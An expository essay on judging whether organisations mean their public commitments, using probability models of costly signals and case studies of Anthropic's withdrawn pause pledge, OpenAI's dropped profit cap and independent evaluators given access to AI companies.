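Outside checks deter theft less when they often miss it. If an auditor would discover a theft of 9 only one time in four, the penalty would have to be more than 27, on top of returning the money, to deter a manipulator who cared only about his gains. Many promoters couldn't pay that much, so the backer may do better to improve the audit or limit how much the promoter can take.

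The people who run the checks have motives too. An engineer who hopes the promoter will hire him again may approve bad work. The backer should therefore choose and pay the engineer herself, and make sure the promoter can't dismiss him or change the contract after taking control of the project.

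## Judging an organisation that says it serves the public

So far the backer has had to judge one promoter with one motive. If he runs a company or a charity, his colleagues may have joined for other reasons, and somebody else may soon replace him. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that the present director is sincere. There is an even chance that he will leave before the money is spent, and his successor is equally likely to be of either type. The probability that a sincere person will be in charge when it matters is then

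½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65,

which is just below her threshold of two thirds.

An organisation's words are also hard to interpret because its audience includes customers, staff, investors and regulators, who want different things. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, adds that the people who write a statement of ethical principles can sincerely mean it, yet the statement can still be useless for predicting what their company will do.

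### When a company supports a good cause

Many companies post messages supporting a cause after a disaster or on occasions such as Earth Day. In *Reactive Marketing and the Co-Production of (In) Authenticity*, Desai and Liu (2025) model a supporter who sees such a message and decides whether to endorse it. They call a company good if it has a real connection with the cause through its business or past investments, and bad if it has none. They stress that these labels do not measure moral character, so the model concerns whether a company's record matches its words rather than what its motives are.

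The message costs nothing, but an investigator looks into the company's history and publishes a verdict, which may be wrong. Let g be the probability that a company is good before it posts anything, and b the share of bad companies that post. Good companies always post. The investigator confirms a good company's message with probability p and a bad company's with probability q. After a confirmed message, the probability that the company is good is

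pg / (pg + qb(1 − g)).

Suppose 20 per cent of companies are good, the rest are bad, and all of them post a message. The investigator confirms 90 per cent of the good companies' messages and 30 per cent of the bad companies'. The probability that a confirmed message comes from a good company is then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43 per cent. For a disputed message, it is 3 per cent.

Endorsing a good company raises the supporter's payoff by 1, and endorsing a bad one lowers it by 1, so she should want to be at least 50 per cent sure. But she also likes to see herself as someone who supports good causes. If endorsing the message is worth an extra v to her whoever sent it, she endorses it when the probability that the company is good is at least

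(1 − v)/2.

With v at 0.2, she needs to be only 40 per cent sure, so she endorses the confirmed message even though it is more likely to have come from a bad company than a good one. Her wish to support the cause lowers how sure she needs to be but doesn't change her belief. The same would happen to the backer if helping the town gave her a glow worth 5, whether or not the promoter she trusted was sincere. She would gain 15 from a sincere promoter and lose 15 to a manipulator, so her threshold would fall from two thirds to one half.

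Desai and Liu assume that a company decides how often to post before it knows which causes will come up, and then sticks to this policy. They argue that it can stick to the policy because the public sees how often it posts. Without this assumption, the company would decide case by case and post whenever it had any chance of an endorsement. The table applies their formulas to the same investigator, with v at 0.2.

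| Companies that are good | Bad companies that post | When the supporter endorses the message |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | Only if the investigator confirms it |
| 60% | 32% | Always, even if the investigator disputes it |
| 85% | All | Always, even if the investigator disputes it |

In the middle row, bad companies hold back just enough that the supporter still backs a company that posts a message, even after a negative verdict from the investigator. This row has the fewest empty messages, although the verdict never changes the supporter's decision. In the top row, bad companies post every time and hope that the investigator will confirm them by mistake.

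An investigator can therefore increase the number of empty messages while reducing the number that the supporter endorses. If nobody investigated in the top row, only 37.5 per cent of bad companies could post before the supporter stopped endorsing messages altogether. Out of 100 companies, she would endorse 20 good ones and 30 bad ones. With the investigator, all 80 bad companies post, but she endorses only 24 of them, along with 18 good ones.

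Desai and Liu also consider a supporter who gives her first opinion as much weight as the new evidence. If every company posts, the likelihood ratio of a confirmation then falls from 3 to about 1.5, and a dispute also counts for much less. This hurts companies she distrusts and protects those she likes. If she started at 20 per cent, a confirmation would raise her only to 27 per cent and she would refuse to endorse the message. If she started at 60 per cent, she would still endorse it after a dispute, which would lower her only to 49 per cent.

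### Four kinds of costly commitment

An organisation can make its claims more credible by attaching a cost to them. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of cost. The report is mainly for governments that want to show one another what they intend to do with AI, but the four kinds apply more widely.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's example | What the promoter could do |
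|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | Tell a public meeting that he will take no salary |
| **Sunk costs** | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Repair the town hall |
| **Instalment costs** | Later, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing checks on AI systems | Pay for an audit every year |
| **Reducible costs** | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret | Leave a deposit that he recovers after a clean audit |

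These costs help an observer in different ways. Tying hands deters a manipulator only if people would notice the broken promise and punish him for it. A sunk cost is gone whether or not he keeps his word, so it can show how much he wanted to be trusted but can't stop him from cheating later. Instalments give the observer new evidence with every payment, though a manipulator may stop paying once he has what he wants. A reducible cost can favour the honest type if honest conduct is what earns the money back.

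The observer also has to judge how much the cost matters to the sender. A testing laboratory whose cost would ruin a small firm may be a minor expense for a large one. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

### How two AI companies released their models

Several companies that develop AI say they do so for everyone's benefit. Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signalling" for all the ways developers can express this, including audits, published principles and scores on tests of fairness. What a company doesn't say or do can also be a signal.

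Rosenstock thinks observers cannot detect intentions and should look for signals that are hard to fake. Only an agile gazelle can leap high in front of a predator, but harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. For signals that are easy to fake, Rosenstock relies on cost, as in Spence's model.

Rewarding a signal can also make it uninformative. In a well-known story, British colonial officials offered a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. If customers and regulators reward a high fairness score, developers have reason to raise the score without making their products much fairer. They can also publish only the tests on which a product does well, much as the furnace salesman left repairs off his chart. Rosenstock therefore warns against relying on any single measure.

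CSET compares two attempts to signal responsibility. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card" describing the model's risks and the tests OpenAI had run. Researchers interested in those risks received it well. But CSET judges that the card did less to show OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's release had alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

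Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. CSET counts the revenue Anthropic may have lost as an instalment cost, and thinks the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report in her role at CSET, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

The delay is weaker evidence if Anthropic expected a reputation for caution to attract staff and investors. Its later conduct is also disputed. A critical essay summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released models that the company itself described as frontier models. One critic says many employees dispute that the company broke any such promise.

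### The pause commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. CSET's term for this kind of commitment is "tying hands".

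Anthropic's commitment was not fully binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes an escape clause that at first applied only in an extreme emergency. In the second version of the policy, Anthropic widened it to apply whenever a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as The Next Web reports. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports and a public list of non-binding safety goals.

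Critics judged the change more harshly. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. One critic in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to abandon them.

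Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Anthropic's broken pledge seems to have damaged mainly the trust of people who had relied on it. Williams and Freund lost less trust than others because they had never thought a pause likely, and on balance they prefer an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the new policy, likewise writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out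 that Anthropic still had the commitment when it was valued at $183 billion and had dropped it by the time it was valued at $380 billion, but concedes that a timeline can't show what anyone intended.

Days after the change, Anthropic was penalised for refusing to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. The refusal is stronger evidence than an untested pledge, although it may also have pleased some customers and staff, and it concerns a different danger from the one behind the pause commitment.

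### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment grew to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $500 million.

The cap on investors' profits took nothing from them until OpenAI had succeeded on an enormous scale. Accepting it in 2019 was therefore weak evidence of what they or OpenAI's leaders would do once profits above the cap were within reach. The cap also left the leaders' influence intact, as in the example of the promoter who gives up his profit.

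In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its cap on investors' profits with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept control and received a stake of about 26 per cent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many. Critics, including former employees, objected that OpenAI was giving investors money it had promised to the public.

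To drop the cap, OpenAI had to negotiate with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and in the process it abandoned a plan to end the non-profit's control. Whether the public lost money by exchanging the cap for shares depends on how large the company becomes, because the non-profit's shares gain value well before the company reaches the size at which the non-profit would have received anything under the cap.

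### The promise of outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Such access is closer to an instalment cost, since a company has to keep providing it.

Anthropic has begun to carry out its promise. In October it gave a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

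*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, describes the terms of that access. Six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of three levels of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

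Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Experts worry about the evaluators' independence too, because the companies choose them. In the marketing model, a friendly investigator has a high q. If he confirmed 60 per cent of bad companies instead of 30 per cent, his approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 rather than 3.

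Money could have a similar effect. Anthropic's second evaluator, Accenture, is a consulting firm that helps businesses use AI, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in that work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report.

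If Anthropic reduced METR's access, outsiders would probably find out, because METR has said that its reports will describe any limits on its work. That makes the promise of access easier to check than the pause commitment, which depended on Anthropic's own judgement of its models.

### What a broken pledge can show

A company may break a pledge because circumstances have changed, because its leaders have changed their minds, or because they never meant to keep it. Outsiders see much the same thing in each case, since a leader who planned to break the pledge from the start can also blame the competition.

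How far a breach should lower an observer's trust depends on how many sincere leaders would have done the same. Suppose 90 per cent of manipulators would break a pledge once keeping it hurt their interests, and the observer starts out 50 per cent confident that a leader is sincere. If 60 per cent of sincere leaders would also break it, for fear of losing ground to more reckless rivals, the breach has a likelihood ratio of two thirds and the observer's confidence should fall to 40 per cent. If only 10 per cent of sincere leaders would, it should fall to 10 per cent. People who agree on every fact about the pause commitment can therefore still disagree about how far to trust Anthropic.

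People who disagree about why a company broke a promise have less reason to disagree about its next promise of that kind. Whatever the motive, the breach shows that the company's word did not bind it once keeping the promise seemed to require giving up too much. Observers should give a similar promise less weight unless something new would enforce it.

Documents from the time of the pledge can help in judging a company's motive. An escape clause written at the start suggests the company had already considered that circumstances might change, though a manipulator would want one too. What employees told outsiders also matters, because a company can deceive people without planning to break its written pledge if it lets them believe the pledge is stricter than it is.

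If competition made the pause commitment impractical, as Anthropic says, the company has reason to press for rules that would also bind its competitors. Williams and Freund think it has done less than this reasoning calls for, though they acknowledge that the political climate makes such efforts difficult. Anthropic says it still considers effective government action necessary and achievable, and it aims to publish concrete proposals for regulation. Observers can check whether it supports such rules when they would slow its own work.
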